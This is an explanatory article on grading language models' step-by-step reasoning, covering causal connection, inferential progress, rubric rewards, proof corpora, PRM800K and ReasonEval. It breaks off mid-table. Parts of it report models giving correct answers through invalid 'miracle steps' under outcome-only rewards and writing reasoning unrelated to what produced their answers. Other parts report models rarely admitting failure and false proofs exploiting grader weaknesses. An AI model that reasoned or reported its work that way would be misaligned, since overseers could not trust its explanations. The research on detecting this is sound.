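# Grading step-by-step reasoning by whether each step follows and makes progress

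## What it means for a step to follow and to make progress

Step grading means scoring each step of a worked solution separately, instead of scoring only the final answer. Interest in it has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they usually write out their working when they answer a problem in mathematics, science or logic. The grader may be a person, another language model or a program.

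Final-answer grading takes less work than grading each step. It compares the last result with a reference answer and ignores the steps before it, so it needs only one known answer per problem. Developers also use it in training, where a reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome-based reward. But a correct answer does not imply correct working, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, and right answers with faulty working are common on hard problems.

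Reasoning has to be divided into steps before the steps can be graded. Many graders split the text at sentences or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the size of a step then depends on the format a model learned in training, and some researchers have a language model split the text instead. The division affects the scores because two lines joined into one step share a single score, so an error in the first line also lowers the score of a sound second line.

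### A flawed solution with the right answer

A rectangle has perimeter 26 and area 40; how long is its diagonal? With l and w for the length and width, a solver writes:

1. The diagonal is √89.
2. Half the perimeter is 13, so l + w = 13.
3. The area gives lw = 40.
4. The two sides together make 13.
5. A rectangle's two diagonals are equal.
6. l² + w² = (l + w)² = 169.
7. So the diagonal is √89.

The answer is right. By Pythagoras the square of the diagonal is l² + w², and since (l + w)² = l² + 2lw + w², the sound route is

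l² + w² = (l + w)² − 2lw = 13² − 2·40 = 89.

The diagonal is therefore √89, about 9.43. (The sides are 8 and 5.)

Step 6 contains the one false statement, because it drops the term 2lw. Step 7 gives the right length but doesn't follow from step 6, since a sum of squares of 169 would make the diagonal 13. Step 1 is a premature answer, stated before any of the steps that would justify it. Step 4 repeats step 2 in words. Step 5 is redundant in the wider sense, because it is true and new but the derivation doesn't need it. Steps 2 and 3 are sound and supply all the numbers the solver needs. The solution never shows the subtraction the problem requires, yet final-answer grading gives it full marks.

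### Two properties of a step

A step has *causal connection* if the problem and the earlier steps justify it. Its *inferential progress* is what it adds towards completing the derivation. A step can have either without the other. Suppose the solver has just written l + w = 13. The step "So 2l + 2w = 26" follows but makes no progress, because it only restates the perimeter. The step "So l = 8 and w = 5" makes progress, because both values are right and the solver can now find the diagonal with one application of Pythagoras' theorem. But it doesn't follow, because 9 and 4 also add up to 13 and the solver has not yet used the area.

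"Justify" has to mean more than logical entailment. The problem statement alone entails that the diagonal is √89, so step 1 would pass an entailment test, as would the correct answer to any well-posed problem, given with no reasoning. A grader of causal connection looks for reasons written out near enough to the step that a reader can make the inference without doing the solver's work.

Causal connection, a relation between statements that holds or fails regardless of who wrote them, is easy to confuse with *causal influence*, which is whether a step affected the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe mismatches in both directions. A model can write steps that are easy to check while its answer depends on something else, and it can depend heavily on steps that are too vague to check.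 *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares the first case to post-hoc rationalisation in people, where logically correct reasons have nothing to do with what produced the conclusion.

Reading the steps more carefully will not show whether the model used them to reach its answer or wrote them afterwards. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that this is true even when a chain agrees with the reference throughout, and that to find out, an experimenter has to change or remove a step and see what happens to the answer. Step 1 of the rectangle solution does look like a sign that the model had its answer early, but the model could equally have derived everything in a hidden draft and then put the result at the top. Step 1 is a premature answer in either case, because that label depends only on the order of the statements on the page.

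Published work often blurs this distinction by using the word "faithfulness" for both properties. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most papers use it to mean logical consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. The meaning of a high faithfulness score therefore depends on the paper.

### Reasoning traces and written solutions

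Many current models produce both a *reasoning trace* and a *written solution* for a problem. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working a model writes before its answer, including dead ends. The written solution is the finished argument it offers to a reader. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) lists false starts, abandoned branches, exploratory guesses and statements that the model later corrects after a "wait" or an "actually" among the things a trace may contain. The paper uses a prompt to have a language model extract the derivation from a trace. The prompt forbids using an abandoned conclusion as the endpoint. It also forbids borrowing missing steps from the final response, because that would make the trace look more complete than it was.

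Sometimes a single text contains both exploration and a solution, and a grader has to separate them. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses a language model to do this. The model returns the number of the paragraph where exploration ends and the solution begins. Phrases like "Let's try" count as exploration. Section headers and a fully written-out proof count as signs of a solution, and a boxed final answer is not required.

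The distinction matters because the same line can deserve different marks in a trace and in a written solution. Take "l² + w² = 169, so the diagonal is 13. Wait, that leaves out 2lw." In a trace, this is a slip followed by a repair, which is a normal part of working. In a written solution, it is a false statement that the writer should have deleted. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that existing graders handle long traces badly because one number per step doesn't distinguish an error the model later corrects from one it lets stand. Backtracking can also do harm, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has a separate label, "reversion", for steps in which a model second-guesses or abandons something that was correct. Step 1 of the rectangle solution would be a harmless hunch in a trace, but it is a fault here because the seven lines are a written solution.

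### Four criteria from the survey literature

The terminology of step grading is unstandardised, and Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many criteria in use into four: factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

*Factuality* (called "groundedness" in an earlier version of the survey) means that a step agrees with the information in the problem. Writing lw = 48 for a rectangle of area 40 would violate it. *Validity* means that a step contains no error, and in practice graders use two standards. For factual questions, the standard tends to be entailment, meaning that a step follows from the earlier ones or at least does not contradict them. For mathematics, it tends to be correctness, such as an accurate calculation. *Coherence* means that the earlier steps supply whatever the step presupposes. *Utility* is how much the step contributes to reaching the correct final answer.

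Factuality, validity and coherence between them cover causal connection, and utility corresponds to inferential progress. All seven lines of the rectangle solution pass on factuality, because none of them misquotes the problem. The remaining criteria separate them:

| Step | Valid? | Coherent? | Useful, if that means "on the reference route"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The diagonal is √89 | yes, deducible from the problem | no | yes, as its last line |
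| 2. l + w = 13 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. lw = 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. The sides make 13 | yes | yes | yes, for a second time |
| 5. The diagonals are equal | yes | yes | no |
| 6. l² + w² = 169 | no | yes | no |
| 7. So the diagonal is √89 | depends on the standard | no | yes |

Steps 1 and 7 show how a true statement can be incoherent. The survey's example is the line "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a solution that never explained where 42 came from. The addition may be exactly what the problem calls for, but the reader can't tell. Shuffling the lines of a good proof has the same effect, because every line stays true but many now come before the premises they rely on. Deleting a line can also cause this. Without l + w = 13, the 13² in the next line of the sound route is unexplained, although a patient reader could still deduce it.

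Many graders treat coherence as part of validity. That is risky with a solution like this one, because a grader who checks only whether a statement can be deduced will pass step 1. But coherence is much harder to judge consistently. Lee and Hockenmaier call it inherently subjective and cite the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of science explanations. One group of researchers annotated it as a necessary step, and another as unnecessary. Readers can take different things for granted, so some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable.

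The "depends" in the table comes from the two standards of validity. Step 7 passes if the grader checks the number but fails if the grader checks the inference from step 6. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) includes a grading prompt with a stricter rule, under which any step that rests on an earlier error is itself incorrect. Step 7 would then be incorrect because step 6 is, which slightly misdescribes the fault. If the solver had written "so the diagonal is 13", the error would have been inherited, because the step would have been a good inference from a bad premise. Step 7 instead makes a new bad inference whose conclusion happens to be true. According to the survey, some recent graders separate the two kinds of error by first working out which earlier lines a step uses.

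### Why utility has two readings

"Contributing to the correct answer" can refer to the derivation or to the outcome, and researchers measure both.

On the first reading, a step is useful if it follows a known correct solution. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 5, 7, 6 and 4, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24, and the step that makes 12 gets credit because it is part of that solution. The weakness of this reading is that it depends on one route. A solver who found the sides of the rectangle from the equation x² − 13x + 40 = 0 and then applied Pythagoras would be right but might match very little of the reference. The test is also lenient. As the table shows, both the premature answer and the repeated step get credit unless the grader checks the order and counts each reference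 line once.

The second reading treats utility as a value function, an estimate of the probability that a solver who continues from this step will reach the correct answer. It requires only the reference answer, with no model solution or human labels, so it scales well. But it can reward a step that contributes nothing to the derivation. Step 1 could score very well because once √89 appears, a model that continues will probably end with √89. Step 6 would probably score badly, since anyone who believes it should conclude 13.

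Researchers building process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, at first hoped to use utility as a proxy for validity. Human labels for validity are expensive, and the researchers assumed that useful steps are mostly valid. According to the survey, later experiments found the two to be complementary. In one, a model trained to approve only steps that were both valid and useful did substantially better than with either criterion alone.

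### Putting progress into labels and numbers

Graders define even the seemingly simple label "redundant" differently. *SCOPE-RL* uses it for a correct step that only restates something already established, as step 4 does. Step 5 doesn't qualify because it is the first mention of the diagonals' equality. It is also neither an error nor a routine calculation, so it would probably be labelled "useful", the category for everything else. *SAFE* (2026), a grading method for questions whose answers combine facts from several places, handles this better because it has one error label for steps that add nothing new and another, "off-topic", for true but useless facts.

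A third label in the same scheme, "overthinking", applies when the earlier steps already suffice to derive the final answer. This makes sense for questions that require gathering evidence, because the solver should stop once it has all the facts. The label works poorly for mathematics. In the rectangle solution, steps 2 and 3 already contain enough to determine the diagonal, so a grader who applied the label literally would penalise the solver for adding the missing subtraction.

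Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning*, use the names "causal connection" and "inferential progress" for two computed scores, both narrower than the properties defined above. For each physics problem a language model first extracts a list of key steps, with weights for their importance. A sentence encoder, a program that turns text into vectors, then measures the similarity M_ij between key step i and sentence j of the solution. Each key step gets an average position in the solution,

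P_i = Σ_j j·M_ij / Σ_j M_ij,

and the causal connection score is the weighted share of pairs of key steps whose average positions come in the right order. For inferential progress, each sentence has a profile, the list of its similarities to all the key steps. Its novelty is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between its profile and that of any earlier sentence, and the score is the average novelty from the second sentence on.

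The rectangle example shows what these formulas measure. The key steps are l + w = 13, lw = 40, l² + w² = 89 and the diagonal √89, all weighted equally, and every similarity is simplified to 1 or 0. Step 6 is matched to the third key step, since an encoder would probably place two versions of the same equation close together. The average positions are then 3, 3, 6 and 4, and four of the six pairs are in order, for a score of 0.67. Deleting steps 1 and 4 raises the score to a perfect 1, even though the false equation and the bad inference both remain. Causal connection tends to put steps in order, but steps can also be in order without it. On novelty, step 4 scores zero, as it should. Step 7 also scores zero, because it repeats step 1, while the false step 6 counts as entirely new.

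The scores track quality to some extent on real solutions. A physics expert rated 200 of them from 1 to 10, and the order score correlated with those ratings at 0.71. Because the expert gave each solution a single overall mark, the correlation is evidence that the score tracks general quality, but weaker evidence that it isolates causal connection. Solutions with correct answers averaged 73.1 out of 100 for order and 6.4 for progress, while those with incorrect answers averaged 67.5 and 5.6. The low progress scores mean that nearly every sentence, in good and bad solutions alike, had a profile very close to that of an earlier sentence, which makes it hard to tell a repeated step from a new one. Yu, Xu and colleagues describe the scores as diagnostic tools and advise combining them with final-answer grading and expert inspection.

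## Marking whole solutions and proofs when the final answer is right

A person who reads a whole solution can catch a false equation or a bad inference that a similarity score doesn't detect. Several research groups have had people with competition or university training grade hundreds or thousands of model-written solutions this way. Some groups record only whether a solution is sound, while others give marks out of 7.

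### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Some of its solutions go through confused or invalid working and then state the correct expression without deriving it. The researchers call this a *miracle step*. In one example, the solver writes a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and gives the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. Step 7 of the rectangle solution has the same form, since the line before it would make the diagonal 13.

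To study how flawed reasoning reaches right answers, they collected 680 responses, four to each of 170 problems. The problems came from two American school competitions and two standard test sets, MATH500 and the harder OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first compared each response with a reference solution and drafted a list of failure types. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then judged every response, and either assigned a type from the list or added a new one. The students could use a search engine and language models, and they discarded five problems that they couldn't judge reliably. The final list has six classes.

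| Class | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The solver divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The solver tests a few values of n and declares the rule true for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right expression appears after invalid or disconnected working | 21 |
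| Unverified assumptions | The solver assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the case in question happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error never reaches the answer, such as x = −5 for x = 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These classes differ a lot in seriousness. A solver can fix a neglected precondition by adding one line, but a solution that relies on a miracle step has no derivation to fix. A count of "flawed" solutions therefore mixes small omissions with solutions that prove nothing.

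Numerical coincidences can be hard to spot. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis, and the solver must find where a point started if it ended at (−7, −1) after six rounds. The model's solution counted each of the three operations as a round, so it undid only two full rounds instead of six. But two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. The solution never uses or mentions this fact.

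The annotators found faulty working in 152 of the model's 403 right answers, or 38%. For this model and a second one combined, which the researchers trained differently, the share was 14% on MATH500 but 53% on OlympiadBench.

Larger models made the same kinds of error. Mang and colleagues had annotators check responses to 32 questions, one per question from each of four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 had faulty working in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers had picked questions on which every right answer from the small model had faulty working, so these aren't general error rates. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether a step was wrong or merely missing.

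One explanation for miracle steps is that the model can produce the answer without the derivation. To test this, the researchers made the small model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed right answer.

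Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in training. Lucky guesses seem unlikely, because the answers to one competition can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and many OlympiadBench answers are formulas. Still, they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. Allowing 64 candidates is also generous, because a model can have the right answer among them without being able to pick it out.

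### Training a model to mark against a rubric

A reward for right answers pays a miracle step as well as a proof. Mang and colleagues replaced it with a *rubric reward model*, a second small model that reads a solution alongside a marking scheme for that problem and gives a score from 0 to 10. They built it in three stages:

1. Gemini wrote a rubric for each problem. Its instructions were to accept any valid method and to use criteria that a marker can observe, such as "correctly writes the distance formula", instead of words like "rigour". The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself got wrong.
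2. Gemini scored a range of solutions against these rubrics. When the researchers checked 1,320 of its scores by hand, they thought 12 were too high and 7 too low.
3. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to reproduce the scores. In the last part of this training, the reward was 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10, so a prediction that was off by 3 points earned 0.7.

The resulting rubric model was better than two alternatives at detecting flawed solutions with right answers. Its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a general process reward model and 0.55 for a model of the same size that had only the list of six failure classes. Its scores also tracked soundness well. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98% were flawed, compared with 18% of those it gave the full 10.

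Mang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same problems, once with the final-answer reward and once with the rubric reward. They measured the share of problems for which at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound working. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, with 1,024 attempts at each, the rubric reward raised this share from 26.7% to 62.6%. The number of miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer derivations with more opportunities for mistakes.

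These figures rely on Gemini's grading because there were too many attempts to check by hand. In a hand-checked sample, Gemini missed only 9 of 304 flawed solutions. But it rejected 93 of the 555 that the annotators accepted, so by the human standard about a quarter of its rejections were wrong. The paper says Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations", but the 98% precision it cites as evidence is the share of Gemini's approvals that were correct. Gemini was about equally strict with both models, so the comparison between them is probably fair.

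The rubric reward's gains look more modest in the same sample. Annotators accepted the working behind 251 of 403 right answers (62%) from the model trained with the final-answer reward, and 304 of 457 (67%) from the model trained with the rubric reward. The number of right answers with flawed working hardly changed (152 and 153). The drop in miracle steps comes from a different count, which left out any flawed solution that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric. I think the safest reading is that the rubric-trained model solved more problems properly and that its remaining errors were milder on average.

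### The Open Proof Corpus

Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare, so someone has to read the argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of human-judged proofs discussed here. It contains 5,062 proofs by six language models, for 1,010 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). About 84% of the problems are at high-school level and the rest are at undergraduate level. The 13 judges had either competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection in their countries.

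Each judge marked a proof as correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in a normal competition. A proof loses about one point for a small slip that is easy to fix or a missed special case that is easy to settle, so it can still pass with one of these.

The rules were stricter about omissions. A proof failed if it called a step trivial when the reason wasn't immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that a quick search wouldn't turn up. Because the models had been told not to skip steps, the judges had to assume that a model that wrote "trivially" couldn't derive the step.

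Two judges read about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. The independence assumption is probably optimistic. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that is easy for one person to overlook is easy for a second person too. For most of the project the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, which could have drawn two judges towards the same faults. Dekoninck and colleagues did check whether the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts more often once the lists appeared, and found no significant change.

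They could compare the two kinds of grading directly on 112 of the problems, which came from four 2025 competitions whose problems have final answers. They kept only solutions with the right answer and had the judges read the working. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Final-answer grading therefore overstated both models' ability and hid a large difference between them.

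The judges' comments describe behavior that no answer key could show. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 olympiad geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often for problems unrelated to geometry, and always when it seemed to be stuck. The models also rarely admitted failure, even though they were told that stating uncertainty was much better than making a false claim. They said they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

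Language models can now do part of this work. On a sample of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the rate at which two human judges agreed. Each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini was least accurate when grading its own proofs, which is a drawback for any system that checks its own work. Proof assistants avoid such errors by checking formal proofs mechanically, but someone has to translate an ordinary written proof into a formal one first.

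### How a rubric awards partial credit

A correct-or-incorrect verdict treats a proof with one missing lemma the same as a blank page. Competition markers instead use a marking scheme, which lists the results that a proof has to establish and gives each one some of the points. A good example comes from Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. The problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme awards:

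- 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case;
- 2 points for a counting argument, in which there are more polynomials than places for a zero coefficient, so two of them must have a zero in the same place;
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- 2 points for proving that a polynomial like that can't have all its roots real and distinct.

A proof can earn at most 6 points if it doesn't justify the reduction, at most 5 if its proof of the last result is flawed, and at most 3 if it stops after the counting argument. It loses 1 point for a minor gap. Working through examples or merely stating theorems earns nothing.

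The checkpoints reward inferential progress, because each is a result that brings the proof closer to the end. The point deductions and caps deal mainly with causal connection. Without them, a solver could earn points by listing true statements in the right order and leaving out the arguments that connect them. The scheme doesn't address redundancy, so a proof loses no points for repeating itself or including irrelevant facts.

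Ma and colleagues used schemes like this to build ProofGrader, an automatic marker. They first collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Five experts then marked the proofs out of 7, treating the scheme as a guide so they could give credit for other valid methods. When more than one expert marked the same proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

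They then compared different ways of marking with a language model. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the information in the prompt. With only the problem and general instructions, o3's marks were 1.68 points away from the experts' on average, and usually too high. A reference solution reduced the gap to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96. Without either one, o3 especially overmarked bad proofs, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many, apparently because it couldn't tell how much progress those proofs had made.

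Asking a model to criticise and revise its own marks added little, so ProofGrader just runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median mark. That mark was off by 0.93 points on average and within a point of the experts' mark 78% of the time, somewhat less often than the experts were within a point of each other.

This agreement depends partly on the shared marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme for the same problem, even one written by the same model with the same prompt, its marks moved further from the experts'. ProofGrader therefore applies a particular scheme roughly as the experts did, but it has not learned a general standard for what a proof is worth. Two reasonable schemes can give the same incomplete proof different marks.

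To see where ProofGrader went wrong, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs had missed the experts' mark by 2 points or more. Marks that were too high and too low were about equally common. ProofGrader often gave too high a mark to proofs that followed the rubric's structure or used advanced techniques but whose central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors, such as a reduction that doesn't work, as minor gaps in justification. A solver who keeps revising a false proof until a grader accepts it can exploit the same weaknesses. ProofGrader gave too low a mark when it penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, deducted twice for one flaw, or demanded a justification for every tiny step.

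Partial credit is still useful for choosing between imperfect proofs. The researchers had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and three experts marked all of them. Choosing the proof that ProofGrader rated highest gave an average expert mark of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for always choosing the best proof. Using a version of o3 that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" gave 2.48, because it could not rank proofs that received the same answer.

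### Fallacies a marker looks for

A marking scheme describes what a good proof contains, but a marker also needs to know what bad arguments look like. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, give their automatic marker a list of seven faults to search for:

- proof by example;
- proposing something without verifying it;
- inventing false facts;
- begging the question, or circular reasoning;
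- solving by trial and error;
- calculation mistakes;
- drawing a wrong logical conclusion, which covers mathematical errors that fit none of the other six.

Human evaluators applied the same labels to 90 Gemini 2.5 Pro solutions to IMO shortlist problems and marked where in the text each fault occurred. The labels overlap with the six classes that Mang and colleagues use to explain how a bad argument reached a right answer, but the labels also apply when the answer is wrong.

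Circular reasoning means using the conclusion to support itself. Suppose the rectangle solver had written: "The diagonal is √89. By Pythagoras, l² + w² = 89. So the diagonal is √89." All three statements are true, and the second and third each follow from the one before. A marker who checks each line only against the previous one will find no fault after the opening claim, which is the line that lacks support. The actual solution isn't circular in this way, since step 6 doesn't use step 1. Its step 7 is a wrong logical conclusion, and step 6 could count as a calculation mistake or an invented fact, depending on why the solver dropped the 2lw.

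A list of faults isn't enough to produce accurate marks, though. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USA olympiad problems, after dropping most of the solutions worth 0 to balance the sample. Given the list and a general description of each mark from 0 to 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 2.32 points on average. Giving every solution the same middling mark would have been off by about 1.87. Gemini could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it rarely gave less than 3 to a solution that made any progress.

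The researchers' fix was to have the model write a rubric first. Their workflow, RefGrader, groups the known solutions to a problem by their main ideas and finds the group closest to the solution it is marking. It then breaks that approach into steps, divides the 7 points among them, and marks the solution. This is fairer to unusual methods than a scheme based on a single reference, as long as someone has published a similar solution.

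The best version for the 2025 problems gave points for each milestone, or intermediate result, that the solution proved in the same or an equivalent form. This reduced the average error to 1.26. Giving the model a similar reference solution without a rubric reduced it only to 2.27, so most of the improvement came from deciding in advance how many points to give for partial progress.

### Marking the rectangle solution out of 7

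The following rubric is illustrative and doesn't come from any published scheme. It gives no marks for an answer without a derivation and doesn't penalise repetition.

| Result | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| l + w = 13, from the perimeter | 1 | 1 |
| lw = 40, from the area | 1 | 1 |
| A valid derivation of l² + w² = 89, or of the sides 8 and 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Pythagoras applied to that result to get √89 | 2 | 0 |
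| **Total** | **7** | **2** |

The solution earns 2 points for steps 2 and 3. Steps 1, 4 and 5 don't change the score. Steps 6 and 7 earn nothing, because the equation in step 6 is false and step 7 doesn't follow from a valid value for l² + w². A generous marker might give 1 more point for recognising that the diagonal depends on l² + w², but 3 out of 7 would still fail under the rules of the Open Proof Corpus.

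A marker without this rubric could easily give a much higher score. The general scale that Mahdavi and colleagues used gives 5 points, enough to pass, for a correct main idea with one small but real flaw. The dropped 2lw looks like that kind of flaw, because the solver could repair it in one line and the final answer is right.

I think 2 is the fairer mark, because subtracting 2lw is nearly all there is to prove in this problem. The rest is reading off two facts and applying Pythagoras. In a long olympiad proof, the same slip in a side calculation might deserve a 1-point deduction. An error is more serious the more of the problem's difficulty it skips, and a marker can't judge that from the faulty line alone.

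### What one overall mark hides

A reader can tell little about what the solver did from the mark of 2 out of 7. Someone who wrote only steps 2 and 3 and then admitted to being stuck would get the same mark. That solver would have made some progress without claiming anything false, whereas the original solver added a false equation and an unsupported answer. To tell these solutions apart, a grader has to report causal connection and inferential progress separately.

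The physics criteria from 2026 are an example of both approaches. Yu and colleagues score a model's physics reasoning separately on the order of the key steps, the novelty of each sentence, and *logical fidelity*, which is how closely the content matches the key steps. To compute logical fidelity, a program pairs each key step with at most one sentence that is similar enough, then takes the harmonic mean of the share of sentences that were paired and the weighted share of key steps that were paired.

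With the same simplified similarities as before, the rectangle solution has 4 matched sentences out of 7, and all 4 key steps are covered. Its fidelity is therefore

2 · (4/7) · 1 / (4/7 + 1) ≈ 0.73.

Repetition and irrelevant facts lower this score, which is an advantage over the 7-point rubric. But a version with only steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 would score a perfect 1 on fidelity, order and novelty, so no combination of the three would penalize step 6.

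Yu and colleagues combine the scores only to choose solutions for training other models. They measure how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the average for the whole dataset, then convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. An average score becomes 0.5, a score one standard deviation above average becomes 0.73, and a score one standard deviation below becomes 0.27. They then take a weighted sum of these numbers and keep the solutions with the highest totals.

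In this sum, a good score on one property makes up for a bad score on another. Suppose order and novelty have equal weights and fidelity is the same for every solution. A solution with its steps in excellent order but a lot of repetition might score 0.73 for order and 0.27 for novelty, while a jumbled solution that keeps covering new ground might score 0.27 for order and 0.73 for novelty. Both average 0.5, the same as a solution that is ordinary in both respects. The first solver should cut the repetition and the second should rearrange the steps, but neither could learn that from the total.

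## Labelling steps as useful, redundant or wrong: PRM800K and ReasonEval

A grader who labels every step separately can record that step 4 of the rectangle solution repeats step 2 and that step 6 is false, which an overall mark can't show. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people label solutions this way. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line. The labellers gave each step +1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative).

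### What the labellers were told

A step got 0 if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context, and free of calculations that a reader couldn't easily check. It got +1 if it also made progress towards a solution. All other steps got −1, so a true statement could get −1 for being off-topic or too hard to verify.

Under these definitions, a labeller considers whether a step makes progress only if the step is sound, so a false step gets −1 however promising its direction. Lightman and colleagues also describe the neutral label more loosely, as a sign of ambiguity, for steps that are subtly misleading or that make a poor but technically valid suggestion. A 0 in the data can therefore mean that a step is true but adds nothing, or that it is valid but dubious.

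Under the labelling guide, a sensible idea could earn +1 even if it later led nowhere, because the researchers wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. Restating an earlier step or writing "Good job!" earned 0. Stalling also earned 0. For example, if a problem asks for the last digit of 2^10000, working out the first few powers of 2 is useful because it reveals a pattern, but eventually another power adds nothing. The guide allowed labellers to switch from +1 to 0 anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10. *VersaPRM* (2025), a later project that covers several subjects, uses nearly the same criteria.

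Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' verdicts at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, for which the researchers had marked the steps a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. The test therefore checked whether people could find errors, but not whether they agreed on which steps deserved +1 and which deserved 0.

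### Stopping at the first error

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternative next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled −1.

Stopping there saved work and made it easier to compare step labels with final-answer grading as training signals. Both show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the mistake's location.

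This rule would probably end the task at step 1 of the rectangle solution, because the guide required a final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning before it, and step 1 has none. Without step 1, steps 2 and 3 would get +1, steps 4 and 5 would most likely get 0, and step 6 would get −1. Step 7, the bad inference with the true conclusion, would get no label.

Solutions like this one are also rare in PRM800K. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model, because the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer. The dataset therefore has many more examples of wrong steps that lead to wrong answers than of faulty working that ends in the right one.

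### What happened to the neutral label

Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model to predict the probability of each of the three labels. They had to decide how to score neutral steps only when they used the model to rank solutions. They counted neutral as positive and multiplied the step scores to get a score for each solution.

With this rule, the model picked one solution out of as many as 1,860 for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. Counting neutral as negative gave 77.4%. Using the lowest step score instead of the product gave 77.6% with neutral as positive and 77.8% with neutral as negative. The highest and lowest of these results differ by four problems.

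A redundant step rarely changes the final answer, so penalising it does little to help a grader used only to find right answers. The neutral label may still carry information despite the result, but testing this required a grader that scores redundancy separately.

### ReasonEval's two scores

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, did this by training language models on PRM800K and keeping all three labels. Their grader, ReasonEval, reads the problem and the solution so far and gives step i three probabilities that add up to 1. It turns these into a validity score and a redundancy score:

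S_validity(i) = p_positive(i) + p_neutral(i)

S_redundancy(i) = p_neutral(i)

By default, ReasonEval labels a step invalid if its validity score is below 0.5 and redundant if its redundancy score is above 0.15. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
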